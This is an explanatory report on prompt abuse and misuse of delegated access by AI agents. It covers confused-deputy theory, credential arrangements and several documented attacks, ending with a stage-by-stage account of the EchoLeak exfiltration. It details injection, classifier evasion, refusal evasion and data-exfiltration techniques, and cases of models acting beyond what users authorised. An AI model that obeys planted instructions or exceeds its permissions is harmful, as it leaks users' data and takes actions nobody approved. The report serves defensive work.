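# Prompt abuse and misuse of delegated access in AI applications: threat patterns and response planning

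## How AI applications come to act with other people's permissions

An AI application is software that sends text to a language model and then displays or acts on what the model returns. To read mail, query a customer database, issue refunds or change personnel records, the application needs permissions, which a user or organisation lends it so that it can work for them. This is called delegated access. An application is an agent when the model itself chooses a series of steps and carries them out with tools.

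Prompt abuse means crafting input so that an AI application does something its makers did not intend. An attacker can type the instructions into the application (direct prompt injection) or hide them in content it reads, such as an email or web page (indirect prompt injection). *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022 and notes that OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks it first among the risks to applications built on language models. The damage an injection can do depends mostly on what the application has permission to do.

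### One request, from words to action

An employee might ask a company's mail assistant to find the latest invoice from the hotel and forward it to accounts. The application sends the model this request along with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of every tool the model can call, including the tool's name and the values it takes. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the tool descriptions go into the same system message as the developer's instructions. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text, called the context.

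The model cannot open a mailbox. It can only return a tool call, a short structured text that contains, for example, the name of a mail search tool and the words to search for. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The surrounding software reads the call and runs the search, attaching a credential to prove to the mail service that it may access the mailbox. The model does not need the credential. With a developer's own tools, Anthropic's Claude receives the tool's description and the result, but not the code that runs in between.

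The mail service returns four emails, two from colleagues, one from the hotel and one from a stranger. The software adds them to the context and sends everything to the model again, including the original request and the tool descriptions. The model then writes another tool call, to forward a message to the accounts department's address. The software executes it with the same credential. The loop repeats until the model returns something other than a tool call, typically a sentence telling the employee that the job is done. The mail service's records will show that the employee's account forwarded an invoice.

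For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs this loop on its own servers, and the model may search and read results several times before the developer's application gets any response. Text from strangers can therefore enter the context and influence the model's next step before the developer's code can inspect it.

Someone can misuse a credential in such a system without stealing it. The credential stays in the software, and whoever influences the text that leads to a tool call influences how the software uses it. The mail service can confirm that the credential is valid, but an ordinary credential contains no record of whose words prompted the call.

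### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, which developers learned to prevent. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and poorly written software pastes them into a query. Parameterised queries stop this by sending the command and the typed value separately, so that the database never treats the value as a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent way to keep data separate from instructions. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. If a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening software to approve it, the model receives that sentence and the recruiter's instructions as tokens in the same sequence.

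Developers of chat models wrap each piece of text in markers for its role, such as user or tool output, and train the model to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how these markers affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from that activity alone. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. When they applied it to a conversation about gardening, the style of the text outweighed the markers. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct marker, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the entire conversation marked as the user's words.

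Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants) rose with this confusion, from 2% where it was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Ye and colleagues also found evidence that the confusion helps cause these failures. When they reworded one family of attacks to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

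Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot. Their reasoning starts from an imaginary observer who receives one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely beforehand, the lowest error rate any observer can achieve is

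P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of representations lie: 0 if they are distributed identically, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible observer still errs one time in twenty. Only complete separation brings the error to zero.

The overlap is obvious for single tokens, since the word "send" starts out as the same list of numbers in an instruction and in an email. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that some overlap remains deeper in the model, where context has altered the numbers. Their argument is therefore weaker than its title suggests, and it gives no estimate of how often a good model will fail. It does rule out a guarantee for any model that fits the assumptions, but it does not apply to systems in which separate software decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

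This kind of failure happens only when someone gets an instruction into the context and the model follows it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) treats these as separate events, because detecting injected wording does not establish that the wording controlled the response.

Even if a model could sort instructions from data without error, a mail assistant would still be in trouble, because real emails are full of legitimate requests. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The difficulty is telling whether the approval is real, since an assistant that ignores all such statements will ignore true approvals too. They also gave an older open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, a set of ordinary business emails containing mild requests, such as a remark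 that an automated reply would be fine. The user had authorised only reading and summarising, but the model sent a reply in about half the cases. No one had attacked the model; it failed to separate the sender's wishes from the user's.

### Whose permission the application holds

The mail assistant's credential was most likely an access token, a string of characters that lets its holder use a service within stated limits. Applications usually get one through OAuth, the standard behind the "Allow this app to access your account?" screen. The employee signs in with the mail provider, so the application never receives the password. Once the employee agrees, the provider issues a token to the application.

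The token's scopes limit what the application can do, and might permit reading mail but not sending it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, observes that a scope such as permission to send email does not specify the recipient, the content or the task. The employee who wanted one invoice sent to accounts has in effect allowed the application to send anything to anyone.

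An access token also expires, often after about an hour. So that users don't have to keep signing in, the provider can also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the application exchanges for new access tokens without any action by the user. This lets an assistant sort mail overnight, but it also means access can continue for months after the user has forgotten about it. To end that access, someone has to revoke the refresh token or the consent behind it, because the application can replace an expired access token. Surapani and colleagues point out that expiry is also a poor match for the task, because a token can outlast the job it was issued for or expire partway through.

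A token from the user is only one way an application can gain authority. With such a token, the mail service applies the user's own rights, narrowed by the token's scopes, so the assistant cannot open a mailbox that the user could not open. A well-built application keeps each user's token separate and uses the right one for each request.

Many business applications work through a shared service account, which belongs to the software and not to any person. A help-desk assistant might query the customer database through one such account for all 400 members of staff. This is convenient, but the account needs enough permission to serve the most privileged of them. The database receives the same identity whoever is asking, so only the application can enforce any difference between what a trainee and a finance director may look up.

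The third arrangement is easy to create by accident. Some no-code tools for building agents let an employee connect a document store once, under their own login, and then share the agent with colleagues. Everyone who uses the agent then reaches the documents with that employee's permissions. The stored credential may be a refresh token or a static API key, which is a fixed secret that works for anyone who has it. Surapani and colleagues note that a service receiving such a key cannot determine whether a call came from the intended agent, came from a compromised one, or was caused by an injected instruction. They describe a related risk from "shadow agents", which appear in no inventory and run on shared keys or one person's grant, so the services they call may log only a generic key.

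### The confused deputy

Software that holds one party's authority and takes requests from another caused problems long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler wrote statistics about its use to a file in that directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Customers who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records, which Tymshare lost.

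Hardy has trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when someone else granted the licence. The compiler could not refuse to write in SYSX, because someone with proper access might want output there. A rule protecting BILL by name would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed. For Hardy, the underlying fault is that the compiler "serves two masters". It carries authority from both the company and the customer, and cannot specify which it is using for a given file.

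His engineers tried a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. He came to favour capabilities instead. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and conveys the right to use it. A customer who wants debugging output in a file must supply a capability for that file, so a customer with no right to the billing records cannot have the output written there.

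Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the story to a formal condition. A privilege is a pair (o, r), an operation and a resource, such as writing to BILL. Priv(U) is the set of privileges a user U holds, and Priv(D) the set held by the deputy D, the program acting for the user. A confused deputy occurs when all four of these statements are true:

1. (o, r) is not in Priv(U).
2. (o, r) is in Priv(D).
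3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r).

The condition can arise without malice or clever wording. An employee who asks a company assistant to list all salaries may just be curious. If the employee has no right to access the personnel database but the assistant's service account does, and the assistant answers, all four statements hold. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses almost exactly this case to define the confused deputy among AI agents.

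### Two shapes of misuse

In the mail assistant example, the stranger's email could contain an instruction to forward the invoice to an outside address, and the model could follow it. The employee is entitled to forward their own mail, and the assistant would be using the employee's own token, so with the employee as U, the first statement in Gallo's definition is false and the condition does not apply. Something would still have gone wrong, because the instruction came from a person with no authority to give it.

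In user overreach, a person uses the application to do something they have no right to do themselves. In a planted instruction, the user has the right, but someone else supplied the instruction that led to its use. A shared service account or a builder's stored credential creates a risk of overreach. Using the user's own token largely removes that risk but does almost nothing against planted instructions, because any action they lead to within the token's scopes is one the user could have taken.

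Many writers use the older term for both. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) calls indirect prompt injection the confused deputy problem in agent form, and David C describes language models as an "inherently confusable deputy". The usage is defensible, because all four of Gallo's statements are true if the stranger counts as U and the email counts as a request. But it hides a practical difference. To catch overreach, software must identify the user and check an access list for what that user may do. The same check returns "allowed" for a planted instruction, so to catch one, the software must identify which piece of text caused the tool call.

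*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the distinction matters. It tests models with simulated tools in a fictional consulting firm, using pairs of scenarios that are identical except for one fact. In the overreach pairs, the user has the necessary permission in one scenario and lacks it in the other. In the planted-instruction pairs, a document asks for an action, and its author is a verified colleague in one scenario and an unverified outsider in the other. A model passes a pair only if it acts in the permitted case and holds back in the other. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in April and May 2026. On average, a list of the user's permissions raised the pass rate on overreach from 4.9% to 51.8%. A label naming each document's author raised the pass rate on planted instructions from 6.2% to 49.6% but had no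 significant effect on overreach.

Each piece of information helped most with the problem it was relevant to, but neither made the models reliable, and they still failed about half the pairs. This failure rate is the argument for per-call authorisation, in which software outside the model decides whether each tool call may proceed. SudoBench also includes a mixed case, in which a trusted colleague's document contains a request that the permission list does not allow. The software still has to check the list in that case, even though the author is trusted.

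Applications often lack information about the user's permissions and the source of the text behind a tool call. Siu and colleagues traced the code of four related open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and three others in its lineage, and found that none gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of the user's permissions. They also found no code that checked a tool call against those permissions or the source of the text behind it. For OpenClaw this is a declared choice, because its security policy assumes a personal assistant with a single trusted operator. That assumption fails once a team shares the assistant, and even with one operator it gives no protection against text that strangers send to the inbox.

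Deciding exactly when a planted instruction becomes misuse is harder. A recipe that says to bake at 350°F contains an instruction from an outsider, and a cooking assistant should follow it. Siu, He and colleagues therefore count an instruction as indirect prompt injection only if it comes from an unauthenticated source and leads to an action that does not serve the user's task. But in one of their examples, a recipe site includes text telling the assistant which of the user's payment methods to charge. They call this a violation, although buying the ingredients serves the task and their formal test for a secure action would allow it. So an outsider's instruction that selects which of the user's powers to use is not acceptable merely because it serves the task.

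### Prompt abuse with and without delegated access

Security teams are likely to meet a different classification. In March 2026 Microsoft published guidance on its security blog that defines prompt abuse as intentionally crafting inputs to make an AI system perform actions outside its design. It lists three types:

- Direct prompt override, an attempt to force the system to disregard its rules or its developer's instructions.
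- Extractive prompt abuse, an attempt to get private or sensitive information that the user should not see, such as the full contents of a file the application is supposed only to summarise.
- Indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions sit inside a document, web page, email or chat.

Microsoft classifies prompt abuse by technique and aim, whereas the two shapes, overreach and planted instructions, differ in whose permission was missing, and the categories only partly match. Extractive abuse is overreach when the application can read what the user cannot. Indirect injection is the usual route for planted instructions. A direct override might lead to overreach, or it might only produce text that the developer had forbidden, without using any borrowed permission. The employee who asks plainly for the salary list fits the extractive type, since one of Microsoft's examples is an equally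 plain request to list the salaries in a file.

Some prompt abuse does not depend on delegated access. Microsoft illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario based on earlier research into a technique named HashJack. A finance analyst receives a link to a genuine news article. The sender has added text after the # sign in the address, which browsers do not send to the website. When the analyst asks an AI tool to summarise the article, the tool copies the whole address, including the added text, into the model's context, and the model slants the summary the way the sender wanted. The tool sends no email and opens no internal file, and no data leaves the company, but the slanted summary may still lead the analyst to make a worse decision. Narrower permissions would not have helped, because the tool only read a public page. The remedy is to strip the hidden text before it reaches the model.

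## Users who get more from the application than they are allowed

Users need little skill to get more than they are allowed, and a plain question is often enough. Preventing this requires knowing whose permission the application used and which check its builders left out.

### One account for every user

Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* describes a pay database with three permissions: to read one's own pay, to read everyone's pay, and to change anyone's pay. An engineer has only the first. A compensation planner can read everyone's pay but not change it, and the head of finance can do both. All three employees use the same assistant.

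If the assistant reaches the database through a shared service account, that account holds all three permissions, and the engineer can find out what the chief executive earns. The planner's limit no longer applies either, so the planner could use the assistant to give a friend a pay rise. The application does not check each request against the rights of the person making it. Pillar Security's *Privilege Amplification via Confused-Deputy Agent* points out that giving the agent its own carefully limited identity does not add this check. A research assistant that needs to read the whole company's files for indexing can still show the pay bands to an analyst who has no access to personnel data.

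The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to demonstrate the same gap. A logged-in patient can ask a chatbot, which runs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, to explain their records. The chatbot has a tool that fetches a medical history by patient number. The model fills in the number, and the tool returns the matching record without checking that it belongs to the logged-in patient. In the demonstration, patient 1 asked for another patient's history by number and got it.

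Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt restricting the assistant to the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when the patient submitted a web page about an invented diabetes study, with a hidden comment asking for patient 2's full history, the model fetched that history. Hidden instructions usually come from outsiders, but here the user supplied them, so this was still overreach. Claude 3 Haiku dates from 2024, and a current model might well have ignored the comment, but the tool would still have returned another patient's records if a different request had got past the model.

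The fix took a few lines of code in the tool. The tool can either compare the requested number with the one in the login session or take the number from the session instead of from the model. The second version prevents the model from supplying a wrong number, but it would not suit a clinic's staff, who have to look up many patients. After fixing the tool, Quarkslab restored the original, permissive system prompt and repeated the attack with the hidden comment, and the tool rejected the request.

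Limiting how many records a tool returns per call does not stop users from seeing other people's records. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) reports a demonstration by other researchers, who built a travel-booking agent with invented customers and card details in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without writing code. They chose a tool that returns one reservation at a time, expecting this to stop customers from viewing several. The tool did not restrict whose reservations it returned, so when the researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent called it three times and returned all three, card details included.

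### Agents that run as their builder

In February, Microsoft (2026) listed ten misconfigurations that it finds in organisations' agents. One is author authentication, Microsoft's name for letting a shared agent run on its builder's login. In an example from Obsidian Security's *Confused Deputy*, an administrator of Salesforce, a customer database, builds an agent and shares it. A business analyst who has no Salesforce licence asks the agent a question and receives customer data. Salesforce records a normal request from the administrator.

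Obsidian sells software that detects this pattern, but its explanation of why companies miss it is convincing. The agent's configuration, the record of who invoked it, and that person's read permissions are held in three separate systems. Each looks normal unless someone compares it with the other two. The analyst may not know that anything is wrong either.

Builders usually lend their access to the whole company by accident. According to Microsoft, they set an agent to use their own login because it is convenient during testing or because a particular tool defaults to it, and the setting remains after the agent is published. Microsoft's list of ten problems also includes "orphaned" agents, which may keep running after their owner has left the company. In its hypothetical example, a support worker connects a help-desk agent to a company database and turns off the login requirement because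 only colleagues will use it. The agent has more than half of the ten problems.

Administrators of Copilot Studio can forbid the use of builders' credentials, but Microsoft allows it by default. If they do forbid it, each tool requires a live user to sign in, so agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail. A feature that would stop people from sharing agents that depend on a builder's credentials was still in development in July, according to an entry in Microsoft's roadmap (Microsoft, 2026).

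Builders of OpenAI's workplace agents face a similar choice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* warns that when a creator publishes an agent with personal connections, anyone who can use it may be able to read data or act "as the creator". Within ChatGPT, each user can sign in with their own account instead. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that this isn't possible in Slack, a workplace chat program, because Slack can't pause a run while each person authenticates. OpenAI recommends using a service account with narrow access for the shared connection. This protects the builder's data, but everyone in the channel still has the same level of access, as in the pay-database example, though on a smaller scale. By default the agents ask for approval before they write anything, but this does not restrict reading.

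An agent that replies in a shared channel can also expose data to people who aren't allowed to see it. Okta describes a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, in which a chief financial officer (CFO) adds an agent to a Slack channel under the CFO's own login. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent retrieves executive salary schedules along with the budget and posts its answer to the channel, where everyone can read it. Checking the analyst's permissions would have stopped this request, but if the CFO had asked the same question, the analyst would still have seen the reply.

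Okta, which sells software for the purpose, proposes that the agent retrieve only what every reader may see. If Priv(i) is what member i of the channel may read, the agent can draw on

Priv(1) ∩ Priv(2) ∩ … ∩ Priv(n)

and nothing else. In a channel with one financial officer and thirty analysts, this leaves at most what the least privileged analyst could open. The rule is safe if the permissions are accurate, but it removes most of the reason for lending the agent an executive's access in the first place.

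### Customers who bargain with a support agent

A customer has few permissions in a company's systems but stands to gain from a refund. How much the customer can get by persuading an AI support agent depends on whether the agent can change records or only talk.

Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a social media post about a small UK business whose chatbot offered a customer an 80% discount. The customer ordered goods worth thousands of pounds (more than £8,000, according to the technology site KOCPC), and the shop cancelled the order. KOCPC also reports that the owner said the chatbot had no authority over discounts, which staff had to approve. The customer threatened to go to small claims court, and the shop refunded the payment. If the post is accurate, this was a real attempt with no recorded loss. The chatbot could only promise the discount because it had no delegated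 access to misuse.

A chatbot's promises can still cost a company money. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Hinojosa also describes, a tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about claiming a bereavement fare after the flight. Moffatt was an honest customer who relied on what he read, so the case involved no misuse. Hinojosa examines the legal argument of apparent authority, which depends on whether a reasonable customer would have relied on the chatbot. Someone who had worked to extract an 80% discount would find that harder to show.

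Tenable's travel agent had a tool for updating bookings, so that customers could change their dates or the number of guests. The tool also accepted a new price. When the researchers told the agent to change the price from $1,000 to $0, it did. Customers were allowed to edit their bookings, but the agent's connection could edit every field in them, and no one had specified which fields a customer could change.

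Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes an attack that chains several such gaps together in a practice target the security firm built for a hacking exercise. A tester opens a new customer account with a company whose support desk runs on an AI agent. The account should give access only to the customer's own tickets, but it can also add notes to other customers' tickets. The tester then finds an internal service that exposes the keys used to sign credentials, and uses them to gain the role of a support agent and take over other customers' accounts.

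The model recognised some of these steps as malicious or unauthorised and refused them. The tester got past the refusals by concealing the purpose of the requests and pressing the model in other ways. The lab demonstrates that the attack can work, but Bishop Fox does not report how many attempts failed, so its success rate is unknown. The model may not have been necessary for the attack. Its tools sat behind a server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and a customer could send commands directly to that server, which better refusals by the model would not have prevented.

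### Impostors whom the application accepts

All of these users were who they said they were. An impostor is a different problem, because checking permissions does not help when the application checks those of the person being impersonated.

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support tool that Meta had built for people locked out of their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a video circulating on Telegram showed an attacker asking the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, which the attacker could use to reset the password. Attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's Chief Master Sergeant. They also claimed to have taken short account names that allegedly resell for more than half a million dollars.

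The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list a breach that affected 20,225 people, which occurred on 17 April and was discovered more than six weeks later, on 31 May. The true number may be lower because, as SecurityWeek notes, Meta's count may include account owners who had legitimately reset their own passwords.

It is unclear how much the attackers had to persuade the assistant. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares such chatbots with human support staff, who can also fall for a persuasive caller. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, instead says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and attributes the failure to a bug in "a separate code path", which did not check that the email address in the request matched the one on the account. If Meta is right, the attackers needed very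 little persuasion. Under either explanation, that check would have stopped them. Two-factor authentication also kept them out of the accounts that used it.

Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found a flaw in ServiceNow that could have done far more damage to each organisation it affected. The flaw has been patched and has no known victims. Companies use ServiceNow for support tickets, staff requests and other internal work, and employees can reach its chatbot from outside programs such as Slack. To accept a message from outside, ServiceNow has to verify that the connecting program is genuine and identify the employee who is writing.

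The platform poorly verified both the connecting program and the employee in a set of connections designed to let outside software communicate with its AI agents. The program authenticated with a secret that was identical in every customer's installation. The platform then identified the employee only by the email address in the message, without requiring a password or second factor. Anyone who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore send messages to the system as that administrator.

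Costello considers this a fairly small risk by itself. An impostor could send a message to the human support desk in the administrator's name, but the replies would go to an address the impostor didn't control. The AI agents made the risk serious, because the same connection could start any active agent that the impersonated person had permission to use, even one the company had never made available in a chat channel. ServiceNow shipped an example agent that could create records in any table of the database. In Costello's proof of concept, this agent created a new user and gave it the administrator role. He then reset the new account's password and logged in.

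The agent's record-creating tool ran in a supervised mode that asked for confirmation before each change. Costello could not see the question but could guess when it would come, so after waiting eight to ten seconds, Costello sent a message telling the agent to go ahead. The approval came through the same connection as the request, so anyone who could fake one could fake the other. A confirmation step protects against a model's mistakes, but not against the person who made the request unless someone else has to confirm.

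AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the secrets and removing the example agent. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reports no known exploitation at the time of publication, and the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, also lists exploitation as "none". Customers who run ServiceNow on their own machines had to install the fix themselves. Costello argues that requiring a second factor when linking an outside identity to an account would have stopped the attack at its first step. Enforcing the company's single sign-on at login would not have been enough, because an attacker could have told the agent to enable another way in.

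### When the user was already entitled to the file

Now suppose the pay assistant has no service account and searches company files with each user's own token. The engineer asks what the chief executive earns and still gets an answer, because someone in finance saved the salary list to a shared folder that every employee has permission to open.

This is oversharing, because the engineer could have opened the file at any time but did not know it existed. The earlier version, with the service account, was escalation, a true confused deputy problem, because the engineer obtained something they could not have retrieved from the database directly. The quickest way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the user could have opened the record without the assistant.

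The repair depends on whether the problem is escalation or oversharing. Escalation is a fault in the application, which needs to apply each user's own limits. That change won't fix oversharing, where the fault is in the file permissions, because the engineer's own limits include the salary list. Cleaning up folder permissions won't fix escalation either, since a service account with access to the whole pay database is unaffected by what the engineer may open.

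Most of the work of fixing oversharing therefore takes place outside the assistant. Microsoft offers reports that show public links, overly broad groups and folders that no longer follow their library's permissions. It also offers tools for finding inactive or ownerless sites, which administrators can archive or make read-only. The task can be large. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* cites research by the data-security company Concentric AI that found 16% of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 organisation was overshared. A common cause is giving a built-in group, which contains everyone except external users, access to sites that were never meant for the whole company.

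The permissions were wrong before the assistant was introduced, but few people would have found the salary list by browsing. An assistant can find it in seconds when someone asks a plain question. Insiders who want to take confidential material, and outsiders who steal an employee's login, no longer need to know where it is kept. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* warns that an attacker who compromises one account can use AI for reconnaissance across every document the account can reach.

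Neither fix would stop a compensation planner from looking up a neighbour's salary out of curiosity. The planner needs access to everyone's pay to do the job, so only the purpose is wrong. An organisation has to rely on records of who read what, and those can fail too. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describes a vulnerability that allowed Copilot to access files without leaving a complete entry in the audit log. A malicious insider could have used it to read files unnoticed. The vulnerability has since been patched, and there are no known victims.

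Well-documented cases of insiders using an assistant in this way are hard to find. In the wider set of user and impostor attacks from 2025 and 2026, very few cases, including the Instagram takeovers, have identified victims. This scarcity is weak evidence that such misuse is rare, because a successful request usually looks like normal activity under a valid credential, and a company that discovers one may have little reason to publicise it.

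### How much of this is new

Quarkslab concludes from its own lab that the confused deputy "isn't an AI issue; it's an authorization issue", and there is a good case for this view. The medical assistant, the travel agent and the Bishop Fox tickets all had a flaw that security testers have long called insecure direct object reference, in which an application gives access to any record whose number the user supplies. Sharing one secret among all customers and giving an account more permissions than its users need are also old mistakes. A competent reviewer could have found most of these faults without knowing anything about language models, and the repairs are just as conventional.

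Natural language makes such faults easier to exploit. An ordinary booking form has no box for the price, so a customer would need some technical knowledge to try changing it. Tenable's agent accepted requests in plain English for anything its tools could do. It first declined to list those tools, but did so when the researchers reworded the question. In the ServiceNow attack, assigning the administrator role required the new user's internal identifier, which the attacker could not see because the replies went elsewhere. The agent had just created the user, so it had the identifier and filled it in.

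Written instructions can also look like access control to the people building an assistant. Quarkslab's stricter system prompt blocked the direct request, so a team that tested only that request might have launched the assistant with the tool still vulnerable. A check in code gives the same result however the user phrases the request, while a written rule depends on how the model interprets it. In SudoBench, that interpretation was unreliable even when the model had a list of the user's permissions. Tools such as Copilot Studio add to the problem by leaving these decisions to employees who have never had to design an access check.

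SANS, a security training organisation, goes further and argues that an agent, unlike a traditional service account of fixed scope, becomes a confused deputy because of how it operates, even without a configuration error. The overreach cases do not support a claim this strong, because each involved a missing check or an unsafe setting that someone could have corrected. The argument is stronger when the user is allowed to take the action but the instruction comes from someone else.

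## Outsiders who plant instructions in what the application reads

In an indirect prompt injection, the user asks for something ordinary and has every right to the data involved. The attacker may have no account with the organisation and needs only a way to put text where the application will later read it. The attack then has to get through four stages:

1. Entry. The attacker's text reaches a place the application reads, such as an inbox, a web form or a calendar. A filter could reject the text there, or the organisation could close that place to strangers.
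2. Retrieval. A user makes an ordinary request, and the software adds the attacker's text to the model's context along with other relevant material. The software could leave out text from strangers whenever a request also draws on internal files.
3. Use. The model follows the planted instruction, and the application carries it out with the user's permissions. A check outside the model could refuse a step that the user did not ask for, and narrower permissions would leave less to take.
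4. Exit. Data leaves, or an action takes effect. The software could block outside addresses or hold a message until the user approves it.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses a shorter test for data theft, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. If the attacker wants to delete a file or change a booking, the third condition is the application's ability to take that action, rather than a way to send data out.

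If p₁ is the chance of getting through entry, and each later p is the chance of getting through the next stage after passing the ones before it, the attack succeeds with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Four defences that each independently stop half of all attempts would let through one attack in sixteen, but that figure is too optimistic because an attacker can often buy the same product and rehearse. Wording that gets past a filter once will usually get past it again until the vendor changes the product. A defence that completely blocks one stage of an attack is therefore more useful than several that make each stage harder.

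### EchoLeak, stage by stage

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a patched vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot with no known victims. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Outsiders cannot open Copilot, but they can email an employee, and Copilot may read that email when it searches. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs used one email to get data out.

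At the entry stage, Microsoft had a classifier trained to recognise injected instructions. Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as if they were for the employee and never mentioning AI. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples, but more examples might not have been enough, because legitimate business email contains many similar requests.

An email that sits unread in a mailbox has no effect on Copilot, so the attackers also had to get it retrieved. Search systems of this kind commonly convert each passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fetch the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. The usual measure of closeness between a question q and a passage d is the cosine similarity

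cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A short email on one subject will be close to only a few questions. Aim Labs sent a long one that the search software would split into passages. Each passage opened with a different subject that employees ask about, such as onboarding or leave, and then repeated the same instructions. In the demonstration, this was enough for Copilot to retrieve the email in response to questions on various topics.

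Aim Labs had considered a subtler method. Using one of OpenAI's embedding models, its researchers found that swapping and adding random characters could reduce the similarity between a text and its altered copy to 0.7, which is lower than the similarity between "greeting card messages" and "exploring philosophy of science". They still expected a language model to understand the altered copy perfectly. An attacker could in theory use many such copies to cover the range of likely questions. Microsoft does not publish the details of Copilot's search engine, so Aim Labs could not tune the method and used the plain headings.

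Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question, so the attack could also have been stopped at retrieval. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw, Reddy and Gujral (2025) propose never putting outside email in the same context as internal documents. This would have stopped the attack, but it would also block legitimate questions that need both, such as whether a client's latest email agrees with the contract. Reddy and Gujral also suggest wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model not to obey anything inside them. This would interfere less with legitimate questions but is less reliable, since Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can outweigh the markers around it.

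At the use stage, the email instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context. This could come from the employee's chat history, the files and messages Copilot had just fetched, or details loaded in advance, such as the organisation's name. The attacker could not search the whole mailbox at will, but did not need to know what it contained. The employee had permission to read all of it, so an access check would have found nothing wrong. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation directs the model to data inside it, and argues that defenders should look for this sign. Aim Labs developed a product to do so. The sign is useful, but an honest client's email asking for the latest figures also refers to internal data.

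Copilot could not send email by itself, as Reddy and Gujral note, so the attack used the answer on the employee's screen as its exit. Aim Labs had to defeat two more safeguards:

- Copilot's software removed links to outside websites from answers. It recognised the common way of writing a link but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. A link of that kind, with the stolen data inside its address, would reach the screen, but the employee would still have to click it.
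- The same variant works for images, which a browser fetches without a click. Here the browser applied a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load images, and the attacker's server was not on it. Aim Labs searched the listed sites for one that would fetch another address on request. A SharePoint service did so only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams service had no such condition. The browser contacted Teams, which it trusted, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the data in the address.

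The email also told the model not to mention it as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

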